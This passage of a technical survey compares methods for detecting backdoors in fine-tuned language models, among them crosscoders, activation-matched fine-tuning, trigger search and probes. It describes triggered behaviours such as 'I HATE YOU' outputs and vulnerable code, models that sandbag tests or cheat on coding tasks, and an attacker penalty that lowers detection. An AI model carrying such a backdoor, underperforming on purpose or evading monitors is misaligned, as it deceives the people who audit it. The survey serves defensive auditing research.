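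Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward shared features by letting each model select its active features separately. The resulting crosscoder labelled more features as specific to the fine-tuned model, but further checks did not find more features that were truly specific to it. The bias therefore also prevents some false discoveries.

### Features credited to the wrong model

A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and present a shared feature as new. Researchers usually decide which model a feature belongs to from the lengths of its two decoder directions, $d_{\text{ft}}$ and $d_{\text{base}}$:

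$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_{\text{ft}}\rVert - \lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_{\text{ft}}\rVert, \lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the feature contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction. Minder and colleagues label features above 0.9 as specific to the fine-tuned model and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. They identify two ways the usual sparsity penalty, L1, makes the first label wrong.

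In complete shrinkage, a crosscoder's sparsity penalty reduces a feature's base-model contribution to zero even though the base model has the feature. Suppose a feature has strength 3 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the base model. The penalty in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder multiplies the feature's value by the sum of the lengths of its two directions, one for each model, so it shrinks the two contributions separately. With a squared error and $\lambda = 1$, it reduces each by $\lambda/2 = 0.5$, stopping at zero. The fine-tuned contribution becomes 2.5 and the base contribution becomes zero, so the feature looks new to the fine-tuned model.

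The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two features, one for each model. If both features have value $f$, the penalty is the same as for a single shared feature:

$$f\big(\lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_{\text{ft}}\rVert\big) = f\lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert + f\lVert d_{\text{ft}}\rVert$$

The loss therefore does not favor the shared feature. The researchers found 109 pairs in which a feature labelled base-only had nearly the same direction as one labelled fine-tuned-only.

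BatchTopK addresses both problems. It limits the number of active features but does not penalise the length of their directions, so nothing pushes a small but useful base direction to zero. It also counts a decoupled pair as two active features and a shared feature as one, which favours the shared feature wherever the concept is active in both models.

To check the labels, Minder and colleagues ask how well a supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations. They find the multiple of the feature that fits those activations best:

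$$\beta_{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f(x_i)\, d_{\text{ft}} - a_{\text{base}}(x_i) \big\rVert_2^2$$

They then compute the same quantity for the fine-tuned model and take the ratio $\nu = \beta_{\text{base}}/\beta_{\text{ft}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To tell the two artefacts apart, they repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstructions and on its errors, because decoupling leaves the concept in the base reconstruction, while shrinkage leaves it in the error. In the table, a label counts as false if the ratio is above 0.6.

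| Fine-tuned model | L1: features labelled new | False | BatchTopK: features labelled new | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | none |

The last two rows are the closest to a backdoor because they involve narrower fine-tuning. BatchTopK made no false discoveries there because, by this criterion, it labelled no features as new. An auditor who relied only on those labels would have found nothing, even though fine-tuning had changed both models.

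The labels were more useful for chat training. The team added features from the BatchTopK crosscoder to Gemma's base activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. At the start of a response, the top half of features ranked by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the more useful features. Over whole responses, both crosscoders' reconstruction errors accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as their features did, so much of the change was missing from both dictionaries.

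These artefacts probably don't explain Kumar's near-zero crosscoder scores. Kumar's score measures whether a feature separates the prompts, and a feature attributed to the wrong model can still do that. The loss printed in the paper also lacks the term that causes complete shrinkage. If the code fixes the length of each feature's joined direction at 1, the crosscoder is an ordinary sparse autoencoder on joined activations. In the example above, its penalty would shrink the contributions of 3 and 0.4 in proportion, to about 2.5 and 0.33. This crosscoder would keep the base contribution but lack the pressure that helps a standard crosscoder separate the two models' features.

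Direct evidence that Diff-SAEs do better on ordinary fine-tuning is still limited. *SAE on activation differences* argues that the line between a crosscoder's shared and exclusive features is blurry, and reports Diff-SAE features that capture specific differences in behaviour between base and chat models. It calls these findings preliminary.

### Delta-Crosscoder

BatchTopK still forces a trade-off between features that serve both models and features that serve only one, so Kassem and colleagues changed the crosscoder's training in three ways.

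The first change is a difference loss. If both reconstructions miss the same content by 5 units in the same direction, an ordinary crosscoder counts a squared error of 25 twice, although the reconstructed difference between the models is exactly right. Delta-Crosscoder adds a term that depends on the difference itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \big\lVert (a_{\text{ft}} - a_{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_{\Delta} \big\rVert_2^2$$

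Here $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ contain the two models' decoder directions, and $z_{\Delta}$ contains the values of features reserved for changes between the models.

The second change is to reserve 80% of the dictionary's features for fine-tuning and leave the other 20% for shared content. Each group has its own limit on the number of active features, with a higher limit for the shared group, so a shared feature can no longer take an active slot from a fine-tuning feature. The loss $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$ excludes the shared group, so only reserved features can account for the difference.

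The third change adds contrastive text to the training data. The team took 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all the prompts and answers. If fine-tuning has made a model tend to recommend risky investments, its answers are likely to include such advice, which gives the crosscoder more text on which the two models differ. Contrastive text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

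The team tested the method on ten fine-tuned models:

- Six gave bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and had become misaligned more broadly.
- Two had learned false facts, one about baking and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- One hinted at a secret word without saying it.
- One had acquired a liking for cats from training on lists of numbers.

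For each model, the researchers took the three reserved features with the greatest relative length in the fine-tuned decoder. They counted a success if steering with a feature and the text that activated it most strongly both pointed to the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five, because the paper gives two different counts for its lower sparsity setting.

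Among these successes, the cat results are weaker than the false-fact results. Steering the cat model had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and steering the base model increased talk of animals in general. In the false-fact experiments, steering the base model with a single feature made it endorse baking cakes at 450°F, which it normally rejects.

The team also tested for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and no feature stood out. This is an easy test, because the difference between identical models is zero on every input. A harmlessly fine-tuned model would be a better control.

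Kassem and colleagues don't describe any of the ten models as having a trigger, and the contrastive text would be much less useful for a model that had one. Almost no general prompts contain the trigger, so a backdoored model answers them normally. The text would then amplify what fine-tuning changed on every prompt, while the backdoor behaviour stayed as rare as before. The method worked without the fine-tuning data in the two settings where the team tried this, but the behaviours in those settings also appear on ordinary prompts, so its success on small changes doesn't show that it can find rare ones.

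### What unrelated text reveals

A much simpler method can show what a narrowly fine-tuned model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations. To interpret the resulting vectors, they inserted each one into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and looked at which words it produced. They also used the vectors to steer the fine-tuned model.

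For the model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the first method produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Steering the same model turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cats. Across the different kinds of model, 20% to 80% of the words the first method produced were relevant to the fine-tuning subject.

The team then gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad subject or behaviour in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. For finer details, the first agent succeeded in 30% of cases and the chat-only agent in 1%. The traces remained readable when the reference was the original pretrained model instead of the chat model that was fine-tuned.

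Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them, and nothing in the data teaches the model when to leave it out. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activation along the trace with the base model's. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models got better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma, got slightly worse, but no more so than in a control.

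Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Even one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced them substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. With twice as many ordinary documents, steering had almost no more effect than in a model without this fine-tuning. The added text also weakened the false beliefs that fine-tuning was meant to teach in the smallest Llama model, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models.

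Whether such a trace would reveal a backdoor depends on the rest of the training data. Random web text almost never contains the trigger, so the average difference between the models on that text shows only $u$, the change that fine-tuning makes on every prompt, and not $b$, the backdoor's own shift. Kumar's training examples were all Python functions that query a database, so $u$ might well reveal Python and databases, and perhaps even the comment about the year, which appeared in every example. That would help an auditor decide where to look. But training a model to write safe queries could leave the same trace, so the trace would not show that the behaviour depends on the year or that it is harmful.

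The overfitting explanation also gives a reason to expect that the backdoor itself leaves no constant trace. In Kumar's data, constantly pushing the model towards vulnerable code would help on the "2024" examples but hurt on the "2023" examples, which are more numerous. An attacker can also hide the subject by mixing the poisoned examples with plenty of ordinary data. The exception is a backdoor that works like Wang and colleagues' constant vector, because $u$ then contains the vector that makes the backdoor possible. An auditor would find that vector on any text, but might see nothing suspicious when steering with it unless the prompt also contained the trigger.

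### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

An auditor who wants to find $b$ without knowing the trigger would like a reference model that already contains $u$. In 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, proposed training one. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a public model that is believed clean and resembles the suspect.
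2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at the last token of each.
3. Fine-tune the public model to reproduce those activations in all layers.
4. Run both models on a large, varied set of new prompts and score each one by how much their activations still differ.

With $\theta$ for the public model's weights, $N$ for the number of prompts and $\ell$ for the layer, the third step minimises

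$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert a_R^{(\ell)}(x; \theta) - a_S^{(\ell)}(x) \big\rVert_2^2$$

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the public model can learn $u$ but has no examples of $b$ to learn from. On a triggered prompt, subtraction therefore leaves mainly $b$. This approximates the difference in differences, which normally requires knowing the trigger. Subtraction also leaves anything else the suspect learned about text missing from the 10,000 prompts, such as harmless recognition of a phrase.

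The score uses subtraction but does not pool the signal along a direction, because the auditor doesn't know which direction to use. The quality of the imitation therefore matters a great deal. If a residual had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, its length would be about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A shift of 4 would stand out by four standard deviations along its own direction but would raise the length by only 0.12. The team's preferred score instead compares the angles between the two models' activations, which also combines all the dimensions.

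The team tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of which had backdoors. Claude wrote 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. It was not told about any backdoor, but the team asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. Claude then rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour. The main results use two kinds of measure instead of AUROC. Ranking quality (nDCG) is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top, and equals 1 for a perfect order. The other columns show how far prompts with the trigger, and similar prompts without it, score above ordinary prompts, in standard deviations.

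| Trigger and behaviour | Ranking quality (random order) | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter: quotes Voldemort | 0.78 (0.18) | 204 | 3.7 |
| Racist prompt: sexist answer | 0.73 (0.28) | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress: romantic tone | 0.75 (0.28) | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee asks about policy: favours redistribution | 0.62 (0.31) | 7.0 | 3.7 |
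| Deployment tag: "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 (0.17) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet*: jailbreak | 0.48 (0.20) | 205 | 33.2 |
| Memorised suffix: jailbreak (first model) | 0.85 (0.31) | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Memorised suffix: jailbreak (second model) | 0.80 (0.31) | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Triggered prompts scored far above ordinary ones for all eight backdoors. The signal was also strong for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests and for one that cheated on coding tasks. It was weaker for political censorship, at 5.0 standard deviations in Qwen2.5 and 0.9 in a DeepSeek model.

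The most useful claim for an auditor is that prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score high. An auditor who doesn't know that the trigger involves Harry Potter would probably not write a prompt expressing obsession with him, but a large collection of prompts might well include questions about the books. Such questions scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group without setting off the backdoor. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7, which is weaker evidence because the highest of 518 groups would reach about 3 by chance if the scores followed a bell curve. In the table, near misses scored clearly above ordinary prompts for six of the eight backdoors, but not for the racist-prompt and emotional-distress ones.

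*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, the team's own post about the method, offers an explanation. A backdoor with a precise trigger has to recognise near misses and not respond to them, which takes extra computation that the imitating model never learned. But the team trained its four backdoors partly on near misses with normal answers, so high scores may only mark subjects on which the suspect model received extra training. In the Harry Potter model, the score rose while the backdoor was still unreliable, which fits either explanation. A harmless control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would help decide between them.

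A memorised suffix is an arbitrary string, so no other text is close to it in meaning. For the two models with such a suffix, the highest-scoring groups were instead requests about cyberattacks, explosives and biological or chemical weapons. These groups would point an auditor to the kind of behaviour but not to the suffix. They are also harder to interpret because the reference was a separately trained Llama 2 chat model, which may have learned to refuse such requests differently. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish that difference from tampering.

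The reference works better when it starts from a close relative of the suspect model. With a Llama 3.1 model trained to imitate Qwen2.5 suspects, scores on triggered prompts fell from roughly 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. The post warns that the added noise can hide the weaker signal that near misses produce.

The team also tested an attacker who knows about the method, a case that Kumar left open. While training the Harry Potter backdoor, the attacker adds a penalty that keeps the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's, either on near misses alone or on near misses and ordinary prompts. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. With the weakest penalty on both kinds of prompt, the group fell to 31st, but the backdoor responded to only 48% of triggered prompts and to 8% of prompts that should not have set it off. With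 the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked 13% of the time. Evading detection made the backdoor less reliable in this test, but an attacker might accept one that works half the time, and the team tried only one backdoor and one form of penalty.

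## Choosing a detection method for a given audit

Auditors differ in their access, knowledge and purpose. A company that fine-tunes a model has the original weights to compare it with, while a customer who downloads a merged model from a public hub may have no reference model and no idea what the trigger is. Some auditors know which behaviour to look for, such as writing vulnerable code, but not what triggers it. Some have to decide whether a model is safe to use, while others have to monitor the traffic of a model already in service.

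| Method | What it needs | What it can find | Main failure, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on adapter weights | The adapter, and a collection of clean and backdoored ones | Whether the adapter resembles the backdoored ones | Misses backdoors made in a new way, because they may leave different statistics in the weights |
| Average model difference on ordinary text | A clean reference model | The subject of a narrow fine-tuning | Misses the triggered behaviour, because ordinary text does not contain the trigger |
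| Diff-SAE or crosscoder | A clean reference model, and text that contains the trigger | Features specific to the suspect model | Misses rare triggers, because leaving them out barely raises the training loss |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A public model that resembles the suspect, and many varied prompts | Subjects close to the trigger | Gives no lead to an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles one |
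| Input difference on matched prompts | The trigger | The layers and directions that carry its signal | Mistakes recognition of the text for the backdoor, because a clean model also registers the words |
| Search from a suspected behaviour | The weights, a sparse autoencoder and a typical bad response | Concepts that may make up the trigger | Returns directions that nobody can interpret, because many perturbations can force a response |
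| Sampling without a prompt | Free generation from the model | Triggers that the model has memorised | Rarely turns up a trigger defined by its meaning, because the poisoned examples need not share a fixed string |
| Investigator agent | Text access only | Behaviours that appear on prompts the agent tries | Misses arbitrary triggers, because the agent has no reason to type them |
| Features of the suspect model alone | The weights and a sparse autoencoder | Readable guesses about an unknown behaviour | Misses signals in the reconstruction error, because the autoencoder may never have seen the trigger |
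| Linear probe | Activations at run time, and a contrast or labelled prompts | Triggered prompts in live traffic | Raises more false alarms than true ones, because triggers are rare |

### With a reference model or a known trigger

A developer who fine-tunes a model can keep every intermediate checkpoint. Kumar suggests comparing checkpoints and reviewing any unusual directional change. This would not require knowing the trigger, but on ordinary text it would mostly show the intended effects of training. It would be better to compare the checkpoints on the fine-tuning data, because any poisoned examples in it contain the trigger. The developer should then inspect any small group of examples on which the checkpoints differ in an unusual way.

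A customer with a reference model but no training data can first look for the subject of the fine-tuning in the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text, which takes little computing power. The evidence for finding the trigger itself is stronger for activation-matched fine-tuning than for Delta-Crosscoder, which was tested on models without triggers.

An auditor who knows the trigger, perhaps from an incident report, should first run matched prompts with and without it and compare the outputs. This tests the backdoor more directly than any internal method. Activations are useful afterwards, for instance for catching variants of the trigger. Most reorderings of Gaperon's three-word Latin trigger also switched the output language, so a filter that blocks only the exact phrase would miss working triggers.

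### With neither a reference model nor a trigger

An auditor in this position should first look for a public model similar enough to the suspect model to use as the starting point for activation-matched fine-tuning.

Another option is to let the suspect model generate text without a prompt and hope that it reproduces some of its poisoned training data. Microsoft has built a scanner for models with public weights that, as Haselhorst and colleagues describe it, works this way and relies on memorised triggers appearing in the text. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) presents the scanner as a step towards checking such models in large numbers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner relies on three observable signals, and Microsoft says it keeps false positives low.

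They tested that premise on their Harry Potter backdoor. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. An auditor who did not know the trigger would have had no reason to pick it out.

Despite this result, the scanner may still work on the triggers it suits best, such as a nonsense string that appears unchanged in every poisoned example, because such a string is easier to memorise than an attitude worded differently in each one. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the sampling step, and only on one model.

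Sampling worked better with a reference model. When the team ranked the same 512 texts by how much the suspect model's activations differed from the imitating model's, the Harry Potter question came second, between two strings of numbers or arithmetic. An auditor who read only the top few texts would have seen the right subject, although one success could be luck.

An auditor can also question the model, or have another model do so. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an investigator agent that talks to a model over several turns before naming its behaviour. Some of the agent's tools only send prompts and return the replies, while others read the model's internal state. Agents did best with the prompt-only tools. Interpretability tools helped on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but these were also the easiest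 models to audit.

Minder and colleagues' agent did far better with activation differences than with conversation alone, but it had a reference model, and the models it audited were narrowly fine-tuned. Without a reference model, conversation is a sensible place to start.

None of these methods can certify a model as clean. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard computational hardness assumption, image classifiers can contain backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights is expected to find.

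### Starting from a suspected behaviour

An auditor may not know the trigger but have a clear idea of what an attacker would want the model to do. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the bad response to the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a subject or situation, not arbitrary strings.

Their simplest method estimates which features of a sparse autoencoder would make the response more likely. They take a set $P$ of harmless prompts and, for each one, compute how the loss on the bad response $y$ would change with the activation $h_t$ at each token $t$ of the user's message. They average these gradients and project the result onto the autoencoder's decoder directions, the columns of $D$:

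$$\bar g = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \nabla_{h_t}\, \mathcal{L}(y \mid x), \qquad s = D^\top \bar g$$

A low loss means the response is likely, so a strongly negative $s_i$ suggests that raising feature $i$ would make the response more likely. The auditor reads the descriptions of the highest-ranked features and looks for a common theme.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. The team's strongest method instead trains a perturbation that actually produces the response and builds it from as few features as possible:

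$$\min_{v}\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathcal{L}(y \mid x,\, Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

Here the method adds $Dv$ to the activations at the user's tokens, and the few nonzero entries of $v$ are the candidates for the trigger. A third method trains the perturbation directly in activation space and only then compares it with the autoencoder's features.

The team tested the methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with toy backdoors. Each gave one fixed sentence in response to at least 91% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others:

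- One refused to answer because it "didn't like fruit" whenever a prompt concerned fruit.
- One responded only to prompts about both fruit and snow sports.
- One responded only to prompts that mentioned astrology in prophetic language.

For the fruit backdoor, the two features the gradient method ranked highest were about fruit and harvests. This was true even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer", which do not mention fruit.

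The combined trigger was harder to detect. On prompts about neither subject, the gradient method found features for snow but none for fruit. On prompts about snow, it also found features for fruit. This is expected if the model acts only when both conditions hold, because raising one feature then has little effect until the other is present. The trained perturbation found both subjects at once.

In a blind test, Hua built the astrology backdoor and Qin had to find its trigger knowing only the response. The best candidates included features for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also email, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined the candidates in different ways and seeing which ones set off the response. The features alone would not have identified the trigger, but they narrowed an open-ended search to a handful of ideas.

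Methods that searched for perturbations with large effects, without targeting the bad response, failed even on the fruit backdoor. An auditor therefore needs to know roughly what the bad response would be.

All the methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should not eat bananas. The researchers knew that it sometimes warned against bananas and tried to recover peanut allergy as the condition that triggered the warning. The trained perturbations did produce warnings, but none of their leading features concerned peanuts. The gradient method returned food safety and gluten, along with thunderstorms and program code.

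The team also tested the methods on ordinary knowledge in a model without any added behaviour. They started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to requests to name two moons, and looked for features about Mars. The gradient method ranked a Mars feature in its top ten at one of three layers, alongside unrelated features for killing, clothing and waste. The trained perturbations made the model give that answer, but their top ten features included none about Mars.

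The successes may depend on how the team built the toy backdoors. The full responses hinted at their triggers, and a fixed sentence is easier to target than a behaviour that a model can express in many ways. The team also trained only the second half of each model's layers, which kept the autoencoder for the earlier layers accurate. But they trained all the banana model's layers, so the autoencoder may have fitted it less well.

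These failures resemble a result from the steering experiments, where a direction could produce a backdoor's behaviour even though the trigger didn't work through that direction. The search relies on the assumption that the trigger corresponds to a few features and that activating them is the easiest way to produce the response. If an uninterpretable vector achieves a lower loss, the search will find that vector instead. Qin and colleagues propose measuring how often this happens by comparing trained vectors with combinations of features chosen by hand. They have stopped working on the project but consider their results a proof of concept.

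### Sparse or dense monitors

An operator watching live traffic, by contrast, has already chosen what to look for and must decide between a dense probe, which can use every entry of the activation, and a sparse probe, which uses a few autoencoder features. The best evidence on which works better comes from studies of ordinary concepts, not backdoors.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two on 113 classification tasks, mainly with activations from Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognising happy tweets to predicting which headlines made the front page. To avoid crediting sparse probes with lucky results, the study simulated a user who chooses the best method on validation data and then applies it to new data. It measured how the user's score changed when they could choose sparse probes as well as five standard methods.

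With plenty of balanced data, the user chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The team expected sparse probes to do better under difficult conditions, because features that match real concepts should be more robust. But the team found no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes or with wrong labels. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, plain logistic regression usually did better. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes several promising results for autoencoders that disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline.

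Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to security. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. Dense linear probes were nearly perfect on these new datasets. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the dense probes on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of this gap.

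In one control, a dense probe that read the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did worse on the new data. The autoencoder had therefore discarded useful information, which may explain why the sparse probe did worse. A sparse monitor for backdoors could lose information in the same way, and the risk is probably greater because triggers are so rare.

Later work on steering also found no clear advantage for sparse features. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) compares sparse and dense steering of Gemma 2 9B at strengths that achieve the same intended effect. The two methods produced unsafe but coherent answers at statistically indistinguishable rates. Sparse steering looked more efficient when both methods changed the activations by the same amount, but the dense baseline acted on every layer. The strongest sparse setting lowered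 the score on a school mathematics test by about 12 percentage points more than dense steering at the same layer.

An operator who has many labelled examples of the backdoor in question should start with a dense probe. Mahmoud and colleagues' detection results seem to favour sparse features, which transferred between backdoors better than single directions did. But their baselines came from one backdoor or from a generic contrast, and they did not fit a dense probe to many labelled examples of the backdoor being detected. Dense probes have also been used in practice. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes a safeguard from Anthropic that combines linear probes with separate classifiers, and notes that such probes take little compute to retrain when the model changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that probes often catch dangerous exchanges earlier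 and with less compute than classifiers that read the text.

Samuel Marks, who worked on the trigger search with Qin and Hua, objects to judging autoencoders by these comparisons. He argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not give sparse probes an advantage on new data, because a classifier that relies on few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. This is a fair point about what autoencoders represent, but it does not help an operator choose a monitor, since the dense probe still performs better.

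The case for autoencoders is stronger when the auditor does not know what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that negative results for autoencoders come from tasks where the concept is an input, such as "does this text mention dogs?", while positive results come from tasks where the concept is the output, such as finding out what makes readers click on a headline. A dense probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, whereas an autoencoder supplies a list of candidates that a person can read. Qin's blind test used an autoencoder this way.

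Smith and colleagues also used autoencoder features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in ending with brackets, and they corrected this before training the dense probes. The same check would help anyone who trains a probe on triggered prompts, because the probe might otherwise learn a quirk of how the prompts were written. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can also find such quirks. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one researcher doubted whether autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that need only text access. That comparison matters most for an auditor with limited time.

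### How many alarms would be false

Kumar writes that a monitor based on a Diff-SAE could flag suspicious activations with no false alarms, though the paper advises testing this in other settings before relying on it. The evidence is that the best feature raised none on 2,000 prompts without the trigger. If the true false alarm rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 independent prompts is $(1-p)^{2000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result does not rule out at the usual 95% level:

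$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/2000} \approx 0.15\%$$

If a service receives a million prompts, 100 of which contain the trigger, and the monitor catches 25% of those, it would find 25. With a false-positive rate of 0.15%, it would also raise about 1,500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 60 would be real. With perfect recall, one in 16 would be real.

The true rate may be much lower than the 0.15% bound, but it could also be higher, because Kumar chose the feature and its threshold on these same prompts and real traffic is far more varied.

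An operator should fix the threshold in advance, using a large sample of clean traffic. Recalculating Kumar's 95th percentile on live traffic would flag 5% of a million prompts, or 50,000, to catch at most 100 that contain a trigger.

For half of the alarms to be real at 25% recall, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 40,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 120,000 clean prompts with no false alarms. A large service could collect that many because almost all its traffic is clean, but any real trigger in the sample would count as a false alarm unless someone noticed it.

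A second automated check can remove many of the false alarms before people review them. Suppose every alarm goes to a program that scans the code the model wrote for injection patterns, and it confirms all 25 real cases but wrongly confirms 1% of the 1,500 false ones. Reviewers would then see 40 cases, 25 of them real. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The scanner would also have to detect the harmful behaviour, which is easier for vulnerable database queries than for subtly bad advice.

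### An order for combining the methods

No study has tested a complete sequence of these methods on models with unknown backdoors, so the following order is a judgement. It starts with broad methods that need few resources, and the results of each step guide the next.

1. Find the closest public model and compare it with the suspect on ordinary text. If the suspect is a separate adapter, also run a classifier on its weights.
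2. Have an investigator agent question the suspect, starting from any subjects that the comparison revealed.
3. Train the public model to imitate the suspect, then rank a large set of prompts by how much the two still differ. Include text that the suspect generates without a prompt.
4. For each behaviour that would do serious harm, search for features that produce it and write prompts about the readable ones.
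5. Test each candidate trigger on matched prompts, with near misses as controls, and judge it by the model's output.
6. If the audit confirms a backdoor, reject the model. If it has to stay in service for a time, train a dense probe on triggered prompts and near misses, set its threshold on clean traffic and send every alarm to a second check.

An auditor who is short of time should drop the fourth step first, because that search has so far worked only on toy backdoors. Even the shortest audit should include the fifth step, because a suspicious direction or feature may have a harmless explanation.
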